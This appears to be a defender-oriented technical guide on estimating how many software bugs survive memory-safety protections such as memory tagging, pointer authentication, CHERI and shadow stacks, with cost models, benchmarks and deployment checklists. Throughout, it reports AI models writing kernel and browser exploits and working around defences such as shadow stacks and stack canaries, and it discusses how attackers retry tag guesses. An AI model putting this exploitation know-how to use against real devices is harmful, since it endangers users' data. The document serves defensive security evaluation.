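A surviving bug is one that an attacker can still exploit with the protection switched on. Which bugs survive depends on how many attempts the attacker gets, so the evaluator has to set that number before counting them. Otherwise the estimate will count the odds of a tag match twice.

If a fraction s of bugs survives, and the attacker has N bugs, the chance of holding at least one survivor is

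1 − (1 − s)ᴺ

Nobody has published a measured value of s for MIE or any other current protection, so the values here are only examples. Calif had reported 38 vulnerabilities to Apple by late July 2026, and 400 represents a much larger search.

| Share of bugs that survive | Chance with 38 bugs | Chance with 400 bugs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4% | 33% |
| 0.5% | 17% | 87% |
| 2% | 54% | Over 99.9% |

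The average number of survivors is s × N. If a vendor improves its protection until only a tenth as many bugs survive, and attackers' tools then find ten times as many bugs, the average number of survivors is the same as before.

Many attacks need more than one bug that survives the protection, as Calif's M5 exploit did. Suppose 0.5% of bugs are usable leaks and another 0.5% are usable for corrupting memory. The chance of having at least one of each is then 3% for an attacker with 38 bugs and 75% for an attacker with 400. Needing a pair therefore hinders a small team much more than an attacker with a large supply of bugs.

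Calif did find a working pair, which would have been lucky at these rates, so the true rates for its bugs may be higher than 0.5%. But one success is weak evidence about s, because other teams may have tried and failed without publishing.

### Are the bugs independent?

The formula assumes that each bug survives independently of the others. But real bugs come in families, because programmers repeat mistakes and copy code. If a typed allocator and tagging both miss one parser that relies on the wrong label, they will probably miss similar parsers too. In Calif's work, Mythos Preview was good at carrying an attack over to similar bugs, so an AI search may also produce whole families at a time.

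Suppose the 400 bugs belong to 40 families of ten, and each family survives or fails as a whole. With s still at 0.5%, the chance of at least one survivor falls from 87% to 18%, but the average number of survivors is still two. An attacker who succeeds now has at least ten surviving bugs, so fixing one would barely help the defender.

Attackers can also concentrate on the kinds of bugs that tagging misses. If that raises s from 0.5% to 1%, the chance with 38 bugs rises from 17% to 32%.

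N has to count different bugs, so the number of AI runs is a poor guide to it. Carlini and colleagues told each agent to focus on a different file to make the agents less likely to find the same bug hundreds of times. In a related test, Xiao and colleagues gave Mythos Preview 50 attempts at triggering each of 18 fixed Firefox bugs. It succeeded every time on seven of them, and an attacker would learn little more from 50 runs on such a bug than from one.

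A better formula can't correct for all of this, so a range is more useful than a single estimate. The upper end treats the bugs as independent, and the lower end counts only the families. For 400 bugs and s at 0.5%, the range is 18% to 87%, and a targeted search could push the upper end higher.

### When defenders find the same bugs

Different searchers often find the same flaws. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that the security company Aisle replicated many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, cheaper, public models. This suggests attackers without the best model can find some of the same bugs, but also that defenders can find them first.

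If defenders fix a fraction d of the attacker's bugs before anyone uses them, N falls to N × (1 − d). With 400 bugs and s at 0.5%, fixing half of them lowers the chance of a survivor from 87% to 63%, and fixing 90% lowers it to 18%.

This assumes that defenders are as good at finding survivors as other bugs, but they may be worse. Testing tools are best at spotting invalid memory accesses, which tagging also catches, while a leak like the one in WebDAV involves none. If defenders fix nine in ten bugs overall but only half of the survivors, the attacker's chance is 63% instead of 18%. The number of survivors fixed is therefore more informative than the total number of fixes.

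According to Anthropic's *Defend at the pace threats now demand*, Mozilla's April release included 271 fixes for bugs found with Mythos Preview, more than 20 times the team's monthly average. But when Carlini and colleagues published their results that month, developers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities the model had found. Fadilpašić (2026), in *A potentially dangerous macOS security flaw went unreported*, blames a flood of poor AI-written bug reports to Apple for a serious flaw going unreported.

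Attackers can also learn about a bug from its published fix. Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's managed update service, typically takes seven days to offer a fix to 90% of enrolled devices and forces a restart on day 11. Xiao and colleagues calculate that Mythos Preview would have finished all eight Windows exploits before any of these devices received the update.

The speed of updates can matter as much as s. Suppose a vendor publishes fixes for 400 bugs a year, at random times, and two of those bugs survive the protection. Xiao and colleagues measured a median of 19 days between a public Firefox fix and the release that contained it. With that delay, there is about a 10% chance at any given moment that at least one such bug is public but not yet fixed on users' devices. With the median delay of 181 days that Shehada and Qian found on Pixel phones, the chance is 63%.

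### Putting a price on a surviving bug

If s is 0.5%, an attacker has to try 200 bugs on average to find one that survives. The Windows experiment cost $15,700 for 21 bugs, including the failures, or roughly $750 per bug. At that price, trying 200 bugs would cost about $150,000.

The attacker also has to find the bugs. Carlini and colleagues spent under $20,000 on a thousand runs against the operating system OpenBSD and turned up one serious bug and several dozen other findings. This suggests that each finding costs roughly $500, so 200 would add about $100,000 to the attacker's costs. They warn against using the cost of the single successful run, under $50, because nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

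So with the protection, one surviving bug would cost about $250,000, which is 200 times the price of an ordinary one (about $1,250). A spyware company could still afford that, since Apple says the exploit chains it sees cost millions of dollars. If only one bug in 10,000 survived, the price would be $12.5 million, and the product might not contain enough bugs for the attacker to find one that survives, even with the money to keep looking.

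These prices could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. The Windows machines had no memory tagging, many of the OpenBSD findings would be useless for an exploit, and the price of running models keeps changing. The calculation is still useful for comparing protections. A measure that doubles the price of each exploit attempt adds $150,000 to the price of a survivor, while one that halves s adds $250,000 and also doubles the number of bugs the attacker has to find.

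### The debate over friction and hard barriers

In these terms, friction raises the cost of working on each bug, and a hard barrier lowers s. Carlini and colleagues argue that defences whose value comes "primarily from friction rather than hard barriers may become considerably weaker" against attackers who use models, because models run at large scale get through tedious steps quickly. They class kernel address randomisation and W^X, the rule that memory can't be both writable and executable, as hard barriers.

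One example of friction is a Linux defence that blocks most kernel objects from being copied out to ordinary programs. In tests, Mythos Preview identified which kinds of memory the defence still allowed it to read and built an exploit that read those instead. The complete exploit, which also needed a second bug, took less than a day and cost under $2,000.

Other results also suggest that some defences hold. The model found many kernel bugs that an attacker could trigger over a network, but after several thousand scans it had not turned any of them into a working remote exploit. Carlini and colleagues credit the kernel's combined defences without separating their effects, so this doesn't show which of them were barriers. The result is also limited to one model in spring 2026, and stronger models have come out since.

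Address randomisation is a doubtful example of a hard barrier, because a single leaked address can defeat it and the model found bugs that leak addresses. An attacker therefore needs one more bug to get past it. As AI makes bugs easier to find, this kind of barrier becomes more like friction.

Apple reports that swapping in new bugs could not restore the old exploit chains, which amounts to a claim that s is very low. That matters more than Apple's stated aim for MIE, to make spyware attacks "immensely more expensive and difficult to develop and maintain", which on its own could mean only added friction.

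Calif thinks it "inevitable" that some of the growing number of bugs found by AI will be powerful enough to survive MIE. The formula supports this if the supply of bugs is unlimited, because any s above zero eventually produces a survivor. A real product has a limited number of bugs, though programmers keep adding new ones. If it had 300 and s was 0.1%, the chance that it contained any survivors would be only 26%. Calif's argument is strongest for a large system that changes quickly, such as an operating system kernel.

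One reply is that Calif, by its own account, still needed experts. If only a few people can exploit a bug under MIE, their time to examine bugs limits the attacker more than the number of bugs AI can find. Experts who could examine only 20 of 400 bugs, chosen at random, would have a 10% chance of finding one still exploitable under MIE, compared with 87% if they could examine them all. A model that could pick out the most promising 20 would remove much of this advantage for the defender.

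The need for experts is a real obstacle for attackers, but it may disappear during the life of a phone, so an evaluator should not rely on it in a long-term plan. Calif's exploit shows what one team needed in April 2026. In ExploitGym, stronger models retained more of their exploits when the defences were on. The Kimi K3 agent managed to write to kernel memory with little expert advice, though probably on a target without memory tagging.

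### How much of each protection is a barrier?

Most protections combine friction and barriers, and some add odds that work like either one, depending on how many attempts the attacker gets.

| Protection | Where it is a barrier | Where it is friction | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer authentication | Forging a signed pointer | Finding signing gadgets, weak modifiers or unsigned pointers | Barrier for well-signed pointers, friction elsewhere |
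| Memory tagging | Overflows into a neighbour that always has a different tag | Use-after-frees, if the attacker can retry cheaply | Mixed |
| Typed allocators | Putting an object of one type over a freed object of another | Finding a useful object of the same type | Mostly friction |
| Read-only memory | Writing directly to the protected data | Finding another route, such as a function with permission to write | Mostly barrier |

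**Pointer authentication** counts as a barrier only if the attacker can't test signatures without causing crashes, as PACMAN does. The two bypasses used against iPhones show that attackers will use a separate flaw to get past it. Much of the remaining work is searching compiled code for a way around the protection, which AI agents can do offline at little risk.

Memory tagging is a barrier to overflows into a neighbouring object because neither leaked tags nor more computing power helps the attacker. Against a use-after-free, its protection is probabilistic. It is close to a barrier if the attacker gets one attempt and no leaked tags, but only friction if the server keeps restarting and allows repeated attempts.

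**Typed allocators** rate lower because an agent can do much of the search for a useful object of the same type offline, by listing every type in the program and testing candidates on its own machine. Typed allocators are much stronger when combined with tagging, as in MIE.

**Read-only memory** comes closest to a pure barrier because it doesn't depend on a secret that could leak or on odds that an attacker could improve by retrying. According to Apple's security guide, Apple devices place coprocessor firmware at startup in a protected region where the hardware helps prevent writable mappings, then lock the hardware settings so that nobody can change them later. The weak points are the data outside such regions and, where the system has to update protected data, the code allowed to do so.

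A barrier against one technique lowers s only if the attacker has no other way to exploit the bug. Xiao and colleagues favour mitigations that "retire whole exploit classes at once", and give hardware shadow stacks as an example. Shadow stacks do retire the technique of overwriting return addresses, but in Heelan's experiment GPT-5.2 avoided the shadow stack by chaining ordinary function calls, so the bug was still exploitable.

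The ratings can also differ between parts of a program. Carlini and colleagues describe a stack overflow in the FreeBSD kernel that they might have dismissed after reading the source code, because FreeBSD uses stack canaries. But the compiler setting added canaries only to functions with character arrays, and the vulnerable buffer was an array of integers, so there was no canary to get past. Mythos Preview exploited the bug without help. Jacobs and colleagues warn that defences often fail when an assumption behind them changes. An evaluator should therefore confirm that a barrier exists on the path under attack before using it to lower s.

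## Choosing, combining and re-testing protections

The first job is to find out which protections a device has and which of its programs use them.

### What is available in late 2026

| Platform | Hardware protection | On by default? |
|---|---|---|
| Apple devices with an A19, M5 or later chip | MIE and pointer authentication | Yes for the kernel and many Apple processes; other apps opt in |
| Pixel 8 and 9 with Google's Android | Memory tagging | No; developers and users can turn it on |
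| The same phones with GrapheneOS | Memory tagging | Yes for the system itself |
| AmpereOne servers with Linux | Memory tagging, synchronous only | No; each program has to request it |
| Intel machines with Linux | Shadow stacks for programs, branch tracking for the kernel | Depends on the build |
| Intel machines with Windows | Shadow stacks for programs and the kernel | Depends on the settings and the program |
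| CHERI research boards | Bounds and permissions in every pointer | Only in software compiled for it |

App developers turn on Apple's protections through the Enhanced Security setting in Xcode, Apple's development tool. According to Apple's *Enabling enhanced security for your app*, memory tagging has no effect on devices with older chips. MacRumors' *iPhone 17 Introduces 'Groundbreaking' New Memory Security Feature* (2025) reports that Apple also improved memory safety on those devices, but only in software.

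Kaushik and colleagues note that Google shipped the Pixel 8 with memory tagging off. Android's Advanced Protection, an optional mode for people at high risk of attack, uses tagging on phones that support it, according to Expert Insights' *Apple’s New iPhone Brings Major Security Advances To Fight Spyware*. GrapheneOS, a security-focused version of Android, turns tagging on for its own system software.

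AmpereOne, launched in 2024, was the first data-centre processor to support Arm's memory tagging. Fedora Linux has included kernel support since release 36, but a program's memory is tagged only if its allocator enables tagging. With the standard C library, the operator can turn this on by changing one setting when the program starts.

Intel's processors have had two other protections since 2020, the shadow stack and indirect-branch tracking. The latter lets indirect calls and jumps land only on specially marked instructions. *Software Robustness When AI Finds the Bugs* (Mhassni, 2026), an Intel article, includes a table of what each operating system supports. Linux supports shadow stacks only for ordinary programs and branch tracking only for the kernel. Windows supports shadow stacks for both and uses a software check in place of branch tracking.

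Intel also tested a shadow stack against an exploit that Claude Opus 4.6 had written for Calif, which targeted a stack overflow in the FreeBSD kernel. Intel modified a vulnerable kernel to use the shadow stack, confirmed that the exploit worked with the protection off, and restarted the machine with it on. The processor then stopped the exploit at the first corrupted return address. Because both runs used the same kernel, this is a good test of that exploit. But Intel does not report any attempt to adapt the exploit to get around the shadow stack, as the agent in Heelan's experiment did by chaining function calls. The FreeBSD changes are also just a proof of concept.

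Intel and AMD announced memory tagging for x86 processors in October 2025. In July 2026, Intel still expected to publish the full specification later that year. A buyer choosing x86 servers now should assume that those servers will never have tagging.

### How CHERI checks a pointer

CHERI (Capability Hardware Enhanced RISC Instructions) stores memory-access rules in the pointer itself. *Should Your Database Systems Use Hardware-Assisted Memory Safety Extensions in Production?* (Meignan--Masson, Fink and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works on Morello, Arm's research board. Each 64-bit pointer becomes a 128-bit capability that holds the address, the bounds of the memory it may reach, and permissions such as reading or writing. The hardware also keeps a validity bit for each capability, and ordinary writes cannot set that bit.

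1. When the allocator hands out memory, it narrows a larger capability to the bounds of the new object.
2. A program can make a new capability only from an existing one, and only with the same or tighter limits.
3. If anything overwrites a capability with ordinary data, the hardware clears the validity bit.
4. At each access, the processor checks the validity bit, the bounds and the permissions, and raises a fault if any of them fails.

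In the chat server, the pointer to a 32-byte group name would carry bounds that end at the 32nd byte. A write to the 33rd byte would fail every time, and so would a write that jumps past the neighbouring object. The attacker would have no tag or signature to guess, and learning an address wouldn't help. A fake buffer address in a forged session record would also fail, because it would lack the validity bit. For the same reason, CHERI would probably have stopped the type confusion in Calif's M5 exploit, in which the kernel used an attacker's number as a pointer.

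Meignan--Masson and colleagues ran small test programs 200 times each to compare CHERI with memory tagging. CHERI caught every out-of-bounds access, while tagging caught 89% of them and 88% of use-after-frees. Tagging's miss rates of 11% and 12% are almost twice the 1 in 16 expected from random tags, a gap too large to be explained by chance. The researchers attribute the misses to matching tags but do not explain why there were so many. This is a good reason to measure the miss rate of the shipped allocator instead of assuming it is 1 in 16.

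CHERI still leaves several gaps:

- **Use-after-free.** A stale capability stays valid until the system revokes it. Revocation means holding freed memory back from reuse until a sweep has invalidated every old capability to it. A CHERI version of the FreeBSD system supports this, but Morello's version of Linux does not.
- **Overflows within one object.** The compiler can give each field its own bounds, but it leaves this off by default for compatibility. The researchers measured no extra cost from turning it on.
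- **Leftover data.** Neither CHERI nor tagging tracks whether a program has written to its memory. The WebDAV leak in Calif's exploit would still work.
- **Allocators that give away too much.** SQLite, a small database engine, stores its own records next to each allocation. To avoid rewriting it, the researchers let the program's capabilities cover those records too, so a bug could still corrupt them.
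- **Logic errors.** A faulty rule that makes the wrong user an administrator uses only valid capabilities.

The other drawback of CHERI is the work needed to adopt it. It changes the size of every pointer, so developers have to recompile the program and all its libraries. The team could not move the MySQL database to CHERI because there was no suitable version of OpenSSL, its encryption library. They got another database, DuckDB, to run only simple queries. For tagging, they had to change between 13 and 225 lines in each of six databases, which range from 93,000 to 4 million lines. They describe CHERI as available only on research hardware, so it is worth following but too early to plan a deployment around.

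### What tagging costs to run

The table lists the runtime overhead of tag checks in three papers from 2025 and 2026. SPEC is a standard set of processor benchmarks that includes a compiler and a video encoder.

| Chip and mode | Workload | Average cost | Worst case | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel 8, fastest core, synchronous | SPEC 2006 | 56% more time | 6.6 times as long | Noh and colleagues |
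| Pixel 8, fastest core, asynchronous | SPEC 2006 | 8% more time | 21% more | Noh and colleagues |
| Pixel 8, middle core, asynchronous | SPEC 2006 | 18% more time | 82% more | Noh and colleagues |
| AmpereOne, synchronous | SPEC 2006 | 10% more time | 43% more | Noh and colleagues |
| AmpereOne, synchronous | SPEC 2017, one copy | 3% more time | 14% more | Noh and colleagues |
| Apple M5, synchronous | SPEC 2017, one copy | 2% more time | 12% more | Noh and colleagues |
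| AmpereOne, synchronous | SPEC 2017, 192 copies | 7.6% less work done | 30% less | Kaushik and colleagues |
| AmpereOne, synchronous | Redis, memcached, PostgreSQL | No measurable cost | n/a | Kaushik and colleagues |
| AmpereOne, synchronous | MySQL | 3.6% less work done | n/a | Kaushik and colleagues |
| Ampere server, synchronous | MySQL | 1% or less in most settings | 6% | Meignan--Masson and colleagues |
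| Ampere server, synchronous | LevelDB | 7% in memory, 1% on disk | n/a | Meignan--Masson and colleagues |
| Ampere server, synchronous | DuckDB | Within 5% | 55% on one query | Meignan--Masson and colleagues |

Kaushik and colleagues are Ampere employees, so they have an interest in reporting low overhead. But the academic team's results for Redis (1%) and MySQL agree fairly well with theirs, which makes a small overhead for common databases believable.

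CHERI had higher overhead on its research board, Morello. LevelDB, a storage library, ran 53% slower on average, while Redis ran 5% slower and SQLite showed no measurable change. Larger pointers also raised memory use by up to 66%. Morello is a prototype, so a commercial chip might do better.

The M5 result from Noh and colleagues does not measure MIE's overhead, because they used their own allocator, which tagged every allocation, whereas Apple's leaves larger ones to other protections. They also tested only the M5's fast cores and called the analysis preliminary.

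### Why the measurements differ

The worst phone result comes from the processor's design. In synchronous mode, the Pixel 8's fastest core finishes checking the tag for each write to tagged memory before it starts the next, so a program that writes constantly in a tight loop spends most of its time waiting. The same program slows by only 1% on the phone's middle core, so tagging doesn't have to cause this delay. On AmpereOne, tags sometimes interfere with passing a newly written value straight to a later read. Ampere says it has fixed this in its next chip.

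**The way a program uses memory** matters just as much. The allocator has to tag all the memory it hands out, so programs slow down more if they create millions of small, short-lived objects or reserve large areas and barely touch them. The SPEC compiler benchmark does both. On one set of inputs, it slowed by 29% on the M5, but by only 8% when Noh and colleagues stopped tagging allocations of 32 KB or more.

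The operating system can also cause the slowdown. Memcached, which keeps frequently used data in memory, ran up to 40% slower on AmpereOne. Noh and colleagues found that it slowed even when it used no tags, because Linux had left the processor checking tags on the kernel's own memory. After they fixed this, the worst slowdown was about 5%.

A benchmark understates the overhead of memory tagging if its baseline already has the tagging hardware switched on. Kaushik and colleagues measured the overhead of switching on the hardware separately from the overhead of a program then using it. For MySQL, the first step added 3.7% and the second 3.6%, or about 7% together. For one kind of video conversion, the two steps add up to 10.5%, so Ampere's "single-digit" figure is right for each step but too low for that workload as a whole. A cloud provider has to count the first step for every customer on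 the machine, including those who never use tagging.

The measured overhead also depends on the test set-up. When Noh and colleagues moved the program that generates requests to a separate machine, they no longer found significant overhead for memcached or the web server nginx. A server that spends much of its time waiting for the network has spare processor time for the checks.

One earlier study reported that tagging made sandboxed programs up to 34% faster. Noh and colleagues examined its code and found that very little of the memory had been tagged. When they tagged it properly, some programs took up to 3.65 times as long to run on the same phone. If tagging causes no slowdown in a speed test, the evaluator should check that a wrong tag still stops the program before accepting the result.

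### Closing the remaining gaps

Tagging and pointer authentication leave openings that other measures can close, though each measure has limits of its own.

| Gap | Measure that helps | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| A stale pointer's tag matches by chance | Typed allocator | Useful objects in the same group of types |
| Overflow within one object | Bounds checks added by the compiler | Code compiled without them |
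| Old data left in a new buffer | Clearing memory when allocating it | Leaks of data still in use |
| A hijacked image parser can read every message | Sandbox | Flaws in the sandbox or in the code that receives its output |
| An attacker edits a user's permissions | Read-only credentials | Code with permission to change them |
| Developers keep adding memory bugs | Memory-safe languages | Older C and C++ in the same process |
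| Attackers learn of a bug from its fix | Faster patching | Bugs that only attackers know about |

Typed allocators also make an exploit harder to rehearse. Apple can't give every type its own region of memory, so it groups similar types and chooses the groups at random each time the device starts (*Adopt Memory Integrity Enforcement and Pointer Authentication*, Apple talk, March 2026). An AI agent can practise on its own phone for days, but it will face different groups on the victim's phone.

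**Bounds checks** address a weakness that MIE leaves open. Apple's compiler can add checks on the limits of arrays in C code, including an array inside a larger record. These checks could catch the long display name that runs into the buffer pointer beside it. Developers have to turn the checks on separately and annotate their code with the size of each buffer.

Clearing memory adds little overhead by comparison, because an allocator can use Arm instructions that set a tag and zero the memory in one operation.

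Sandboxing limits what an attacker gains from a bug, but the main program still has to handle the sandbox's output safely. Firefox runs its XML parser in a sandbox and copies the results out before using them, so that a hijacked parser can't change the data after Firefox has checked it. Noh and colleagues found that copying slowed the task by 7% to 13%. Using memory tags to lock the results in place instead slowed it by 1% to 9% on most cores, but by about 40% on the Pixels' fastest cores, where tagged writes are slow, so copying was the better choice there.

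Read-only credentials protect user IDs in Apple's kernel, but no single setting lets an app developer protect the app's own list of administrators in the same way. The closest option in Enhanced Security makes some of the system's internal data within the app read-only.

Memory-safe languages reduce the number of bugs, but rewriting only part of a program leaves the rest exposed. Meignan--Masson and colleagues cite Android figures in which memory-safety problems fell from 76% of vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024, while Google wrote much of its new code in such languages. Apple's talk shows that Swift, a memory-safe language, has the same gap that Jacobs and colleagues found with Rust. C code can replace the address of an error handler that the Swift code then calls. Pointer authentication could stop this call.

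**Faster patching** has become more valuable as AI shortens the time from a fix to an exploit. Apple normally includes security fixes in its larger updates, but in mid-2026 it released some early, according to SC Media's *Apple releases early security updates, citing AI-driven exploit acceleration* (2026). The updates for iPhones, iPads and Macs fixed nearly 30 vulnerabilities, four of them WebKit flaws found with AI tools. Apple knew of no attacks that used any of them.

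Releasing a fix early helps people who install it promptly, but it puts everyone else at risk sooner because attackers can study the fix. Vendors should therefore measure both how soon they publish an update and how long it takes for most devices to install it. Android phones in Shehada and Qian's study took about six months to receive kernel fixes, and no improvement in memory tagging would make that delay safe.

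### A choice for a phone messaging app

Apple's *Secure your app with Memory Integrity Enforcement* gives the example of a messaging app written mostly in Swift that uses an old C library to display images. In the example, an attacker uses a malicious photo to exploit a use-after-free in the library and steal the user's messages.

The attacker can send a photo but can't run code on the phone, which makes the tags hard to discover, so tagging works well. The developer should turn on tagging, typed allocators and pointer authentication together. An option that extends tagging to "pure data" is also worth testing, since image buffers contain almost nothing but pure data.

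How much of this protection the app gets depends on the image library. If the library has its own allocator, its memory may not be tagged at all. If its supplier hasn't built it for pointer authentication, the app can't use that protection until the supplier does. The developer should ask the supplier to support both memory tagging and pointer authentication, and run the image code in a separate, restricted process. Apple offers specially protected helper extensions for this purpose.

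Apple recommends fixing the bugs that tagging finds in testing, then releasing the app in soft mode, where a tag mismatch produces a report but doesn't stop the app. Once the reports show no remaining bugs, the developer turns soft mode off. Tagging doesn't protect users until then, so the release plan needs a date for this step.

Many users will have older phones without tagging. Suppose 30% of users have tagging, and an attacker sends the photo to 1,000 users at random with an exploit that needs one tag guess. It works on all 700 older phones and about 19 of the 300 newer ones, so tagging prevents only 28% of the infections. But it also causes about 281 crashes on the newer phones, and a developer who reads the crash reports can discover the attack, which helps protect everyone else. An attacker who can tell which phone each person has will avoid these crashes by targeting only the older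 phones.

For the older phones, the most useful measures are handling images in a separate process, adding bounds checks to the C code, and replacing the image library with one written in a memory-safe language. The same is true for the Android version of the app, because the developer can't assume that users have tagging switched on. If the team has time for only one large project, replacing the image library would help the most people.

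### A choice for a server

The chat server from earlier sections faces a different attacker. Anyone with an account can send it messages, and it restarts automatically after a crash, so an attacker can keep guessing tags.

On an x86 server with Linux, the operator can use shadow stacks for the chat program, but they don't stop data-only attacks. An AmpereOne server supports synchronous tagging, which can stop some data-only attacks.

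With MySQL's combined overhead of 7%, the operator would need about 108 tagged servers to do the work of 100 untagged ones. That is a modest expense for a service holding private messages. If the chat server lost 30% from tag checks alone, as the SPEC compiler benchmark did, the operator would need at least 143 servers and should first try to reduce the number of small allocations.

Memory tagging works badly when only some servers have it. If half the servers have tagging and an attacker reaches one at random, an exploit that needs one tag guess succeeds on the first attempt 53% of the time. A failed attempt barely sets the attacker back, because the next connection may go to an untagged server. Partial deployment is useful for a trial and for detecting attacks, but the operator shouldn't count it as protection.

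The operator should set up the tagged server in this order:

1. Confirm that the program's allocator supports tagging. Redis normally uses one called jemalloc, which does not, so Kaushik and colleagues switched to the standard C library's allocator for their test.
2. Lock the service or slow its restarts after a few tag failures, and send each report to someone who can investigate.
3. Move the code that reads incoming messages into a sandboxed process with no access to the administrator list.
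4. Measure speed under the server's normal load, with the tagging hardware off, on but unused, and in use.

If the company already owns x86 servers, replacing them all just for tagging may be hard to justify. It could move the most exposed service to hardware with tagging first and spend the rest of the budget on sandboxing and faster updates, which work on any processor. It should not wait for x86 tagging or CHERI.

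### Deployment errors and how they show

| Error | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Asynchronous mode | A deliberate bad write takes effect before the program stops |
| Soft mode left on | The app keeps running after a bad access, and the report says the crash was simulated |
| Custom allocator without tagging | The pointers it returns all have the same tag bits |
| Object pool that reuses memory without changing its tag | An old pointer still works after the pool has reused the object |
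| Allocation function that hides types | One shared function requests memory for the whole program |
| App not opted in | The app's signed list of entitlements has no entry for tagging |
| Older device | The chip is older than an A19 or M5 |
| Memory backed by a file | Linux refuses to tag it |
| Program keeps its own data in a pointer's top bits | Crashes or failed lookups begin when tagging is turned on |
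| Ignored crash reports | Nobody responds to a tag failure that the tester caused on purpose |

The pool error is easy to make because recycling objects looks harmless. Suppose the chat server keeps a pool of session records to avoid allocating new ones. When it reuses a record, the tag stays the same, so a stale pointer to that record always matches. Apple advises using the system allocator or, failing that, changing the tag before reusing the object.

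Functions that wrap the allocator cause a problem that is harder to notice. The compiler works out an object's type from the place where the code requests memory. If every request goes through one wrapper, all the objects get the same type and the allocator can't separate them. Tagging still works, but the typed allocator loses much of its benefit. Developers can fix this by having the wrapper pass the type along.

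A program can conflict with memory tagging by using the same pointer bits. DuckDB stored random values in the top bits of pointers, where the tag also goes, so the values and tags overwrote each other. Meignan--Masson and colleagues had to move the values before tagging would work.

A thread on Apple's developer forum, *Hardware Memory Tag (MIE) enforcement outside of debugger*, shows how several of these errors can combine. A developer with an iPhone 17 Pro turned on tagging and saw different tags in the pointers. But the app didn't crash when it read freed memory or used a pointer with a deliberately wrong tag. In January 2026, an Apple support engineer confirmed that other companies' apps could not yet use the mode that stops a program. Apple had said so only in the release notes for an earlier version of Xcode.

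The developer also believed soft mode had produced no reports, but after learning what they looked like, found two among dozens of ordinary crash reports from weeks before. Anyone who had checked only the app's settings or its pointer tags would have concluded that the protection was working.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Apple Expands RCS Encryption and Memory Protections in iOS 26.4* reports that the beta version of iOS 26.4 let apps opt in to full protection. But Xcode still adds soft mode when a developer turns on tagging, so an app can ship in a mode that reports tag mismatches without stopping them. An evaluator should check the app's entitlements for the soft-mode entry, then try a wrong tag in the released version on a retail phone.

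### When to test again

The release of a stronger AI model is a reason to re-test, because it may exploit bugs that the previous one couldn't, even if the product hasn't changed. To save money, the evaluator can first try the new model on 30 bugs picked at random from those the old model failed to exploit with protections on. If the new model fails on all 30, its success rate on such bugs is probably below 10%. If it succeeds on several, the full comparison is worth repeating. A large drop in the price of an existing model is also a reason to re-test, since attackers can then afford more attempts.

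A new system build can change the allocator, the compiler or the default settings without any change to the app's own code. For example, Apple's Enhanced Security applies its latest version unless the developer chooses one. Version 2 adds guard objects, which replace some freed memory with areas the program can't access. They can stop more use-after-frees, but they can also slow the app or increase its memory use.

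Some checks are quick enough to run on every build: trying a wrong tag and a wrong signature, recording how often tags repeat, and confirming that the crash report arrives. The same checks should run after an update to an image library or allocator. Larger changes, such as a new kernel version, call for another search for signing gadgets and unprotected functions.

A new chip needs new tests because the speed and secrecy of memory tags both depend on the processor's internal design. AmpereOne passes a newly written value to a later read only if their pointers have the same tag. A similar difference in behavior between matching and mismatched tags leaked tags on the Pixel 8, so AmpereOne is worth checking for a leak too. Ampere has changed this part of the design in its next processor to make it faster, so results from AmpereOne won't carry over.

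When a bypass is published, the evaluator should reproduce it on the product's own hardware and software, because it may depend on a detail that the product doesn't share. Mhassni describes how researchers at the CISPA Helmholtz Center in Germany recently got around Intel's protections on Linux by abusing the way the system handles signals. These are messages that Linux sends a program after an error such as a bad memory access. The weakness was in Linux, and the researchers worked with its security team on patches. An operator who relies on shadow stacks should confirm that every server has those patches, then run the attack again to check that they work.
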